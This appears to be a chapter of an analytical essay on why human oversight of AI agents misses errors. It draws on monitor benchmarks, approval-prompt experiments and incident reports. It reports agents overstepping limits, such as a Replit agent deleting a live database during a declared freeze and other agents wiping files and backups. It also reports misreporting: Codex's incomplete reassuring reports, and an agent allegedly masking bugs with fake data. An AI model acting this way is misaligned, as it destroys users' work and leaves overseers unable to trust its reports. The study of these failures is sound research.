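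Codex then ran all 24 problems under this assumption. It checked the number of problems and the number of evaluations for each, and both checks passed because neither involved randomness. Codex relied on the assumption again when it calculated that the new method had lowered the average from 42.64 to 30.60, and when it decided to keep the method. Its final report mentioned the fallback but also stated that the run had used the same configuration and seed, which would have reassured a reader who wondered about it.

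In a second run, Sun and colleagues added instructions and tools that made Codex review its changes before reporting. Codex found the difference, restored the separate streams and repeated the comparison, getting 28.59. The new method did better in both runs, so the hidden change did not affect the decision, but nobody could have known that without the second run.

In a different task, the hidden fact did change the decision. A candidate classifier got 90 of 120 test cases right, against 86 for the existing one. Eight of the 80 extra samples in its training data were altered copies of test cases, so part of its advantage may have come from training on the answers. Without the review, Codex adopted the candidate and reported an improvement but didn't mention the copies. With the review, it disclosed them and kept the existing classifier.

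This can happen without the agent concealing anything. A likely explanation is that the model never singled out the assumption as a choice, so when it wrote the report, it treated the assumption as one routine step among many. Sun and colleagues built five such tasks from known problems and ran each once with the review and once without, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

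### Results that looked finished

Checking the result may not catch an agent's bad assumptions. The computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied had set up checks on results, and one agent passed them with a method the researchers rejected.

The agent's task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's figures fell within the tolerance the researchers had set. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

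This is an error even though the number was acceptable. The method would give a wrong answer for a group whose chosen fly was unusually slow, and it discards the variation between flies that the researchers wanted to keep.

Ryo also described an error that can make the numbers wrong while the graph still looks convincing. To label each moment of a fly's leg movement as standing or swinging, an agent has to line up the leg's speed with a separate record of when the fly was walking. Some of this work passes between the programming languages Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs without an error message. Ryo does a quick check of whether the left and right legs alternate on the graph, as they do when a fly walks, but they may well still alternate when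 the labels are wrong.

These silent defects matter more to the argument about late detection than the deletions. The owner of a deleted folder will eventually notice that it is gone, but a researcher with a plausible graph has little reason to check it before moving on to the next experiment.

### Asking another model to find the hidden choices

If the user has no time to read the trace, another model could read it for her and point out the choices she should check. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test how well such monitors work in software projects. It covers choices that the agent has not raised with the user and that affect the task's goals, its constraints or how its outcome is interpreted. Each of its three parts contains 100 examples.

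The eight models tested included versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Each model worked first from the ordinary code or session record, then from a version that grouped related evidence and linked it in a graph. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Part | What the researchers did | What the monitor had to find | Ordinary record | Organised record |
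|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted requirements, usually four or five, from a project's description and left its code alone | Important behaviour in the code that the description no longer covered | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Changed five documented behaviours in the code in ways that the existing tests did not catch | The lines that had changed | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off real sessions with coding agents just before the user objected to something | The choice the user was about to object to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

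Two other models judged the answers for SpecGAP and FeedbackTrace and could give half credit. The SilentSwap scores measure how closely the monitor's line numbers matched the altered code. Organising the record helped a good deal with code but hardly raised the best score on real sessions. Longer sessions were also harder. For three of the monitors working from the ordinary record, the share of sessions with at least one correct piece of evidence cited fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest.

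Sun and colleagues examined where three of the monitors had failed with the organised record. The monitor had been given the relevant events in every failure from the real sessions and in roughly 70% to 80% of those from the other two parts. Most failures therefore occurred because the monitor did not recognise what the events meant, which is a further reason to doubt that showing a reader more will be enough.

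They also produced false alarms. In a separate test on 50 sessions that warranted a disclosure and 50 that did not, GPT-5.6 Luna, working from the ordinary record, flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. GLM-5.3, with the organised record, distinguished them much better, flagging 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. But if only ten sessions in a hundred contained something the user should know, at those rates she would get about five useful warnings and 14 false ones, and miss the other five problems.

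These scores probably understate what the models can do, because Sun and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for six of them and set it low for the other two. The benchmark is easier than real monitoring in another way, because in the main test of real sessions the monitors knew that every session contained a choice worth raising. A user eventually noticed and complained about each of those choices, so the benchmark, like the incident records, leaves out choices that nobody noticed.

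### Why a typed prohibition is weak

Agents sometimes take actions that the user has prohibited in writing. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a declared "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent's written instructions prohibited changes without explicit permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

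In Lemkin's screenshots, the agent said it ran the command because the database "appeared empty". Such an explanation is weak evidence, but if it is right, the agent went from an unchecked assumption to a seemingly irreversible action in a single step. It could do this because it had direct access to the live database during development.

A typed rule is only one part of the text the model uses to generate its next tool call. The rule makes a forbidden call less likely but not impossible, and compaction may remove it. Wang and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as "a request the agent weighs against others".

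A technical permission, by contrast, is enforced by the software that carries out the tool calls. The model can still request the deletion, but the software will refuse. Replit responded to the incident largely with this kind of restriction. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and live databases. Replit now documents that the database address in an agent's sessions leads to the development copy, so an agent that ignored eleven warnings would destroy test data rather than live data.

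Operator's safeguard against unwanted purchases seems to have been closer to a typed rule than a technical barrier. OpenAI intended the agent to ask for confirmation before buying anything. After the egg purchase, the company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that the model itself decided when to ask. A payment page that required a code from the journalist's phone would have stopped the purchase even though Operator had not asked for confirmation.

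Permissions protect only the resources that somebody thought to restrict, and an agent may inherit a person's wider access, as Amazon's Kiro did. They also can't control the reasoning behind the actions they allow. No access setting would have stopped the laboratory's agent from using one fly for the whole group, because it was allowed to read the file and calculate an average.

### Whether better instructions would solve the problem

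A sceptic could reply that most of these cases result from poor instructions and have little to do with control. The journalist could have added "don't buy anything", and the plan for the classifier could have ranked accuracy above recall. Many users do work this way. The users Zhang and colleagues studied tried to prevent trouble by carefully managing what they told the agent and how much they asked it to do.

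Lemkin's instruction to the Replit agent to change nothing was about as clear as a user can make it, so the deletion was not a failure of instruction. The Stack still dismissed the affair as "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup" ("vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI). Backups existed, but Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim that it could not roll the database back. He later recovered the data himself and told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. According to TechTarget, he had also complained on 17 July, before he reported the deletion, that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. It is fair to ask why he left it connected to anything valuable.

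The objection is stronger for the fly experiment, because a sentence requiring a separate average for each fly would probably have prevented the shortcut. The laboratory's members argued about how much guidance of this kind to give. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one used more computation and so cost more. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving the agent little to do but assemble it. Her concern was about testing agents fairly, but ordinary users have a similar problem, because to write down every step that matters, they must already know the method and have done much of the thinking they hoped to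 delegate.

Some choices also arise only during the run. Nobody writing the plan for the search comparison could have been expected to include a rule about random numbers in case Windows refused a permission. A general instruction to report every departure from the plan would help, and the review that Sun and colleagues added to Codex was partly such an instruction. But this still relies on the model to recognise its departures. In the original run, Codex reported the fallback but missed the one consequence that affected the comparison.

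## Why people who are supervising still miss errors

Some errors remain even with careful instructions and a second model reading the trace, and the deployer of a supervised agent expects a person to find them. Engineers relied on human supervisors in the same way in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft for decades before AI agents existed. Psychologists who studied those supervisors found that even skilled and motivated people missed a lot.

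### The out-of-the-loop problem

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which describes plant operators whose job had changed from controlling a process by hand to watching a computer control it. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest, mostly noticing that something is wrong and taking over. These are the hardest parts of the job, and operators had stayed able to do them by doing the routine work that the computer now does.

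Operators who only monitor a process also lose track of what it is doing. An operator in manual control works from a mental picture of the plant's present state and where it is heading. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to form this picture. An operator who has only been watching and suddenly has to act has minimal information to go on. Someone answering an approval prompt is in much the same position. The prompt interrupts her other work and describes one action from a run she has not been following, and she is unlikely to spend fifteen minutes catching up before she answers.

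Later researchers call this picture situation awareness. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the aviation research, gives its three levels as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. For the owner of the shared folder, projection would mean foreseeing that every other pair of files with the same name is at risk from the rule that lost her one budget.

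A person can have the first level of situation awareness without the others. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed while approaching Strasbourg. According to SA Technologies, a company that specialises in situation awareness, the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) point out in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that the display showed the number but not the unit, which appeared only on the selection button. The pilots could therefore read the setting correctly and still misunderstand it.

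People whose awareness has slipped because a machine is doing the work are "out of the loop". Gouraud and colleagues take their definition of the problem from Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, who tested it in 1995. Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and varied how much control the people kept. When the expert system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss largely to people watching an answer arrive instead of working it out themselves. Because they measured decision time, their result shows how slowly people recover from a failure they know about, but not how many failures they would overlook.

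*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later experiment in which 30 people divided a task with a computer in various ways. People found it harder to recover from an automation failure when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. Users of agents also hand over the execution. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, users made most of the planning decisions but only a fifth of the execution decisions.

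Sharing the work more evenly between people and automation may help, but the evidence is limited. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies have systematically varied the degree of automation and that their results are somewhat mixed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a broad review, concludes that people have better awareness under partial automation than under full automation, though generally not enough to overcome the problem.

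### Watching for something that rarely happens

Attention also fades over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants traditionally tried to prevent this by making operators log the readings at intervals. But people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "allow" demands even less than copying a number.

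Complacency, by contrast, develops because the system has been working well. According to the definition Gawron quotes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of incidents in American aviation, complacency comes from "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The more reliable the automation is, the more naturally people make this assumption and the less often they test it.

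Gouraud and colleagues describe the first experiment to demonstrate complacency, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran. People with no pilot training used a flight simulator with three tasks: keeping a marker on target, managing fuel and watching the engines for faults. When they did all three by hand, they detected over 70% of the engine faults. When automation watched the engines and they supervised it while doing the other two tasks, their detection rate fell substantially. It did not fall when supervising the automation was their only task.

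Most people use an agent so that they can do something else while it runs, which makes it hard to supervise. A user who only watched the folder run might well catch the second budget, at least in the first half hour, but the agent would have saved her little work. In 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 that Gawron discusses, the most common lapse in situation awareness was failure to monitor, and the most common reason for that was distraction by another task. The crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed near Miami in 1972 were so occupied with a landing-gear indicator light that they did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

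Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong, and to discount evidence against it. Unlike a complacent supervisor, who doesn't look, a supervisor with this bias looks but defers to the system. For example, the owner of the folder might see that the two budget files have different sizes but approve the deletion anyway because she assumes the agent compared them. An alarm directing her to the files would do little to help, since she was already looking at them.

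These findings apply only partly to agents. Aviation automation may fail once in ten million hours, according to Gouraud and colleagues, while agents make mistakes often enough that regular users see many. That ought to make users less complacent. But pilots have training, alarms and a clear idea of what the aircraft should be doing. Bainbridge thought that an operator without such an idea had "an impossible task". If managers install a computer because it decides better or faster than people can, nobody can check its decisions as they happen, and the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable.

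She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. Agents tend to work around faults instead. When Windows denied a permission during Sun and colleagues' search comparison, Codex found a fallback and carried on. A program that couldn't find a fallback would have crashed, and somebody would have investigated.

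### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Approval prompts seem to avoid the worst of this problem, because the software determines when the user has to check and she only has to read the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people read these prompts.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and approved or refused its actions. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

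The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model called a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it labels harmful. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both to agree would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone.

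Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout. After enough prompts, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which researchers and developers call approval fatigue.

Some of the decline may come from differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the late group or whether the timing of the command was random. Testers who approved everything without reading would probably have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. If the late group had more of these testers, its figure would be lower even if nobody had grown tired.

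The setting was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own code and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work, but even if they caught dangerous commands four times as often, they would still miss nearly half.

The comparison with the automated check deserves more caution than the testers' result. Anthropic published it when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, and the company has an interest in promoting a mode that lets Claude work longer without interruption. The experiment scored the check only on dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% and been useless, so a fair comparison must also include the share of harmless commands that the check blocks. The same announcement still recommends that people review Claude's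 actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that people miss six dangerous commands in seven.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97. The approval rate is therefore evidence of inattention only alongside a test like the planted command, where the right answer is known.

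Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of this difference isn't due to attention, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else. Even so, it shows that the same people will readily refuse an agent when they have a view on the question. A plan arrives once and describes the work in terms of the user's goal, while a permission prompt may be the fortieth of the afternoon and consist of a command she would have to decode. In the folder example, a user would be more likely to object to "I will treat files with the same name as duplicates" than to forty separate requests to delete a file.

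Many users turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This bears on the open question in premise 1 of how many approval prompts people will tolerate. Each new prompt makes users more likely to approve the next one without checking it, or to turn them all off.

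### Present, active and effective

The testers who approved the planted command were involved in the way many deployers care about, because the agent could not proceed without them and a log of the session would show a human decision at every step. But a supervisor can do much more than approve each step and still provide no protection.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully people think they have checked an agent's work), behavioural oversight (what they visibly do to check it) and effective oversight (whether they find and fix the error). The experiment measured all three at once.

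Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect, which caused automatic checks to fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The code had to pass the checks before participants could submit it, and they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

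Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They had worked on the others too, and Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
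| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two by less targeted checking.

Most of the loss comes between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. One task shows why that was not enough. The agent had to add up a member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled amounts, but its code ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider that the code might mishandle refunds.

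In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant. The models that read agents' traces in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues failed in a similar way, usually because they missed the significance of events in those traces.

People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who had found and fixed the defect were barely more confident. A deployer would therefore learn almost nothing from asking supervisors whether they are sure. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the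 task where they caught it.

Visible activity was also a poor guide to whether participants fixed the silent defect, so an employer who judged supervisors by their clicks would probably reward the wrong ones. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, but they did not type faster or move the cursor more when they succeeded. They typed nothing for 62% of the time on the successful tasks and 43% on the others, presumably because they were reading or thinking.

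Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Prior experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed.

The 39% depends on which defects were chosen, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so it is not a general rate at which people catch agents' errors. The tasks were also short and unimportant, and one participant said that they "felt low stakes" and so did not need as much effort. People might miss such errors because they cannot catch them or because they do not bother to, and Dissanayake and colleagues heard both accounts in preliminary interviews with 12 other regular users of AI. One said that it was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, and another that, when busy, "I might not even realize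 that I am doing it mindlessly."

The distinction matters for premise 5 because a user who knowingly skips a check has less of an excuse than one who thinks she has made it. The confidence ratings suggest that most participants who missed a defect had done as much checking as they thought the task needed.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Several people interviewed beforehand said an obvious failure had made them start paying attention. One said that an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". If this effect lasted, agents that occasionally failed in obvious ways would keep their supervisors attentive.

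Overall, participants in the experiment were about as likely to fix a silent defect after an obvious one (40%) as before it (39%). They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. A single correct task may have been enough to restore their trust, which could explain why the overall rates barely differed.

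That would fit the older research on complacency, but the second figure is based on six people. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in 22 tries (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after they adjusted for this.

Learning about one's own mistakes seems to have had a more lasting effect. Participants did the six tasks in two rounds, and after the first the researchers showed them how their solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They recognised defects more often when they checked, though they did not check more often. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and tested more thoroughly. Practice may account for part of the improvement.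 Average confidence hardly changed.

Ordinary users rarely get this kind of feedback. If the owner of the shared folder approves the deletion of the wrong budget, nobody tells her. She finds out when somebody needs the file. By then she may not connect the loss with the prompt, and it may be too late to do much about it.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

People miss errors during a session, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents also makes people worse at it over time. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer", and say that extended use of AI systems wears away the attention, critical judgement and subject knowledge that a supervisor needs.

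Bainbridge had already argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, that people recall knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it, and that they acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. An operator who takes over in an emergency therefore has to do something unusually difficult while out of practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, someone whose first job is approving an agent's code lacks the experience of a programmer who wrote code for fifteen years before supervising an agent.

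The strength of the evidence for the claim depends on the period in question, and for a single session it is fairly good. The vigilance studies, the flight simulator experiment and Anthropic's test with planted commands all support the claim over that period, even allowing for doubts about who reached the fiftieth prompt.

The claim that overseeing agents for months or years weakens people's ability to spot errors rests mostly on argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links AI use to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and overreliance, along with users' own reports of disengagement. They also cite initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced connectivity in the brain. This makes the claim plausible, but brain connectivity during essay writing differs from the ability to spot a faulty refund calculation, and people can be wrong about their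 own decline. The claim needs a study that tests the same supervisors before and after a long period of overseeing agents, and the paper describes none.

In the silent-defect experiment, better programmers caught more defects, so if supervising agents erodes programming skill, it should erode detection too. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who seldom did, and they should have done worse if the damage were large and quick. This is weak evidence against such erosion, since the sample was small, participants rated their own experience, and the heavy users might have been more skilled to begin with.

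Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though this part of the argument is more speculative. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If tired supervisors approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on their approvals could favour agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next supervisor's job even harder. This follows naturally from how such training works, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened.

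They also answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while it keeps running. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up, which is partly a forecast. People improved between rounds of the silent-defect experiment, which suggests that they can adapt within an hour or two if somebody shows them what they missed. A stronger reply may therefore be that supervisors are rarely shown the errors they missed.

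Mitchell and colleagues consider better tools and explanations only a partial solution, because users rarely engage with every detail of an explanation, and explanations can themselves be wrong or increase misplaced trust. According to the National Academies, more transparency helps only once a person is paying attention to the system. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from where they are looking. Even a clear display of both budgets would not help a user who is answering email in another window.

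Mitchell and colleagues instead propose a mixture of design and working practices. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, or a user could record her own decision before seeing the agent's. Employers could rotate people between supervising and doing the work themselves, and stop rewarding sheer volume of output. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work and give supervisors who miss them a break or retraining.

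Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a system's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planted errors need not reduce trust if supervisors know about them and nothing harmful can happen, as in Anthropic's experiment, but they would have to be frequent if their effect wears off after one success. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors would also amount to surveillance of employees, and they did not test any of these measures on people supervising agents.

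The last objection they consider is that better-aligned systems, which reliably do what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on user preferences cannot replace oversight if users prefer agents that make them less watchful. A more modest version of the objection is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's automated check, though far from perfect, did much better on the planted commands than the people it would replace, and fatigue did not affect it.

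Bainbridge accepted that automatic alarms have to monitor for rare faults because people cannot, but she asked who would notice when the alarm itself was not working. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. A person who has left routine approvals to the check for several months would have less recent practice than the testers, and less reason to expect that it had missed anything.

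## How a delay in noticing turns into damage

A missed error does not always cause damage. If the owner of the shared folder overlooks the agent's rule about matching names at one check-in and spots it at the next, and the agent has only read files in the meantime, she loses a few minutes. Premise 4 concerns cases in which the agent keeps acting on the error until somebody stops it. The damage then depends on how fast the agent works, how slowly people react, and how much later work relies on the mistake.

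### The stages of delay

The time between an error and its repair falls into five stages, which have different causes.

| Stage | From | To | In the folder run | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The error | Its first visible sign | The agent adopts the rule about names, and nothing on the screen shows it | An automatic test that compares the contents of files |
| Unnoticed | The first visible sign | Somebody noticing | "Removing duplicate: budget" appears while the user answers email | An alert, or a second model reading the trace |
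| Undecided | Noticing | The decision to step in | She wonders whether the two budgets differ | A view of both files side by side |
| Stopping | The decision | The agent actually stopping | She presses pause, but a script that is already running carries on | A stop control that also ends running commands |
| Repair | The stop | A sound state | She looks for other files the rule affected | A file history, and a trace that links deletions to the rule |

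The hidden and unnoticed stages together make up the detection delay. A design that shortens one stage often does nothing for the others. A louder alert can't reveal an error that has no visible sign yet, and a faster pause button doesn't help a user who hasn't noticed the error. An approval prompt holds a single action until the user decides, so there is no detection delay for that action if she reads the prompt.

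In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the early stages of failure in seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models attempted tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. In each of 1,184 failed runs, human annotators revised a model's draft annotations to mark the decisive error, the lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of the error. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the lock-in by about step 12 and a visible sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

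Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and the lock-in was one step, although these figures might suggest it was usually five. There was no gap in 39% of the runs, while about a fifth stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and it assumed the command had worked. By step 6 it was locked into the wrong folder, where it wrote every page. The first visible sign of the mistake was an error at step 23, when it tried to save the pages to the repository. A person who stepped in then could simply have moved the pages. Lock-in therefore marks the point where the agent stopped recovering, which may come well before repair is impossible.

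Zhao, Li and colleagues also tested whether a second model could shorten the delay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the opening part of a run and judged whether the run had passed its lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the failures when given just the task's name and 29% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the lock-in. Most of its correct alarms therefore came too late to save the run, though they could still have warned the user not to rely on the result.

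### Fast harm

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon classed 60 of their 695 incidents as "no timely intervention", meaning that the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it. Fifty-four of the 60 occurred at high autonomy. In these cases the hidden stage may be short, and the trouble is that people react far more slowly than software acts. From the first visible sign onwards, the number of harmful actions is roughly

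actions taken = rate × (noticing time + deciding time + stopping time).

Any harmful actions during the hidden stage come on top of this.

Claude Code's deletion of 48,000 files gives an idea of how quickly damage can accumulate. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, but while rebuilding a test environment, the agent mistook junctions, the pointers to the live files, for ordinary folders. The deletions also damaged the project's Git repository, and the developer could not recover the file history it held. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so the details depend on one person's account.

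The agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. If the developer had been watching and had needed two seconds to notice, two to decide and one for the stop to take effect, the agent would have deleted about 2,330 files in those five seconds. To lose fewer than 100, the developer would have had to notice, decide and stop the agent within about a fifth of a second. Slowing the agent reduces the loss as much as speeding up the person. At one deletion a second, the developer would lose only five files with the same reaction time, but an intended deletion of 48,000 files would take more than 13 hours.

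The formula assumes a steady rate and many small actions of similar importance, so it is of little use when one command can do all the damage. In another of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a Cursor coding agent was doing a routine job for the company PocketOS. It used an access token that was meant for managing internet domains but that also permitted destructive changes to the live system. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, so only a check before the command ran would have helped.

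The 48,000 deletions may have been another such case. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, they came from a cleanup script the agent had written. Starting a script can take a single tool call, so a user who insisted on approving every action might have seen only one prompt. To recognize the danger, she would have had to read the script and know that some of the folders were junctions.

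### Slow harm

Wang and colleagues classed 152 of the 695 incidents as undetected failures, in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Of these, 114 occurred at low autonomy and 38 at high. In one low-autonomy case, the consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the fabrications after the report was published.

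One of the high-autonomy cases involves Lovable, a service that builds applications from a user's description. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that in February tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an educational application featured on Lovable's showcase page, where it had more than 100,000 views. The access check was reversed, so it blocked logged-in users and gave full access to anyone who had not logged in. The application exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. TechRadar adds that a visitor could delete accounts, change credit balances and send bulk emails without logging in, and that the AI-generated code looked entirely functional.

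The inverted check was in the one application that Khan examined. An earlier study, from May 2025, sampled 1,645 applications built with Lovable and found that 170 let anyone reach personal information. Wang and colleagues combine these two findings when they write that more than 170 applications shipped with this flaw. The wider problem is real, but the earlier study doesn't show that all 170 applications had the same error.

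Anyone who tried the application once with an account and once without would have found the inverted check within minutes. It stayed hidden because nobody with a reason to look made that comparison. Khan's discovery did not end the delay, because somebody else had to decide to fix the faults. He reported them to Lovable's support channel, which closed his ticket without a response.

How long such an error survives depends on how often somebody checks and how good the checks are. Suppose a person checks a run every k steps, and each check catches an existing error with probability c. If the error occurs just after a check, k − 1 more steps follow before the next one, and if it occurs just before a check, none do. When the error is equally likely at any step, the average is (k − 1)/2. Each check that misses the error gives the agent another k steps. On average it takes 1/c checks to catch the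 error, and all but the last of them miss it, which makes (1 − c)/c misses. An error is therefore followed, on average, by

(k − 1)/2 + k(1 − c)/c

steps before somebody catches it.

| Steps between checks (k) | Chance that a check catches the error (c) | Average steps before the catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 39% (28 of 71) | 40 |
| 20 | 17% | 107 |
| 5 | 17% | 26 |
| 5 | 5% | 97 |

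The catch rates come from the silent-defect experiment (28 of 71) and from early and late prompts in Anthropic's test with planted commands (17% and 5%). They are only illustrative, because neither study measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes at routine checks.

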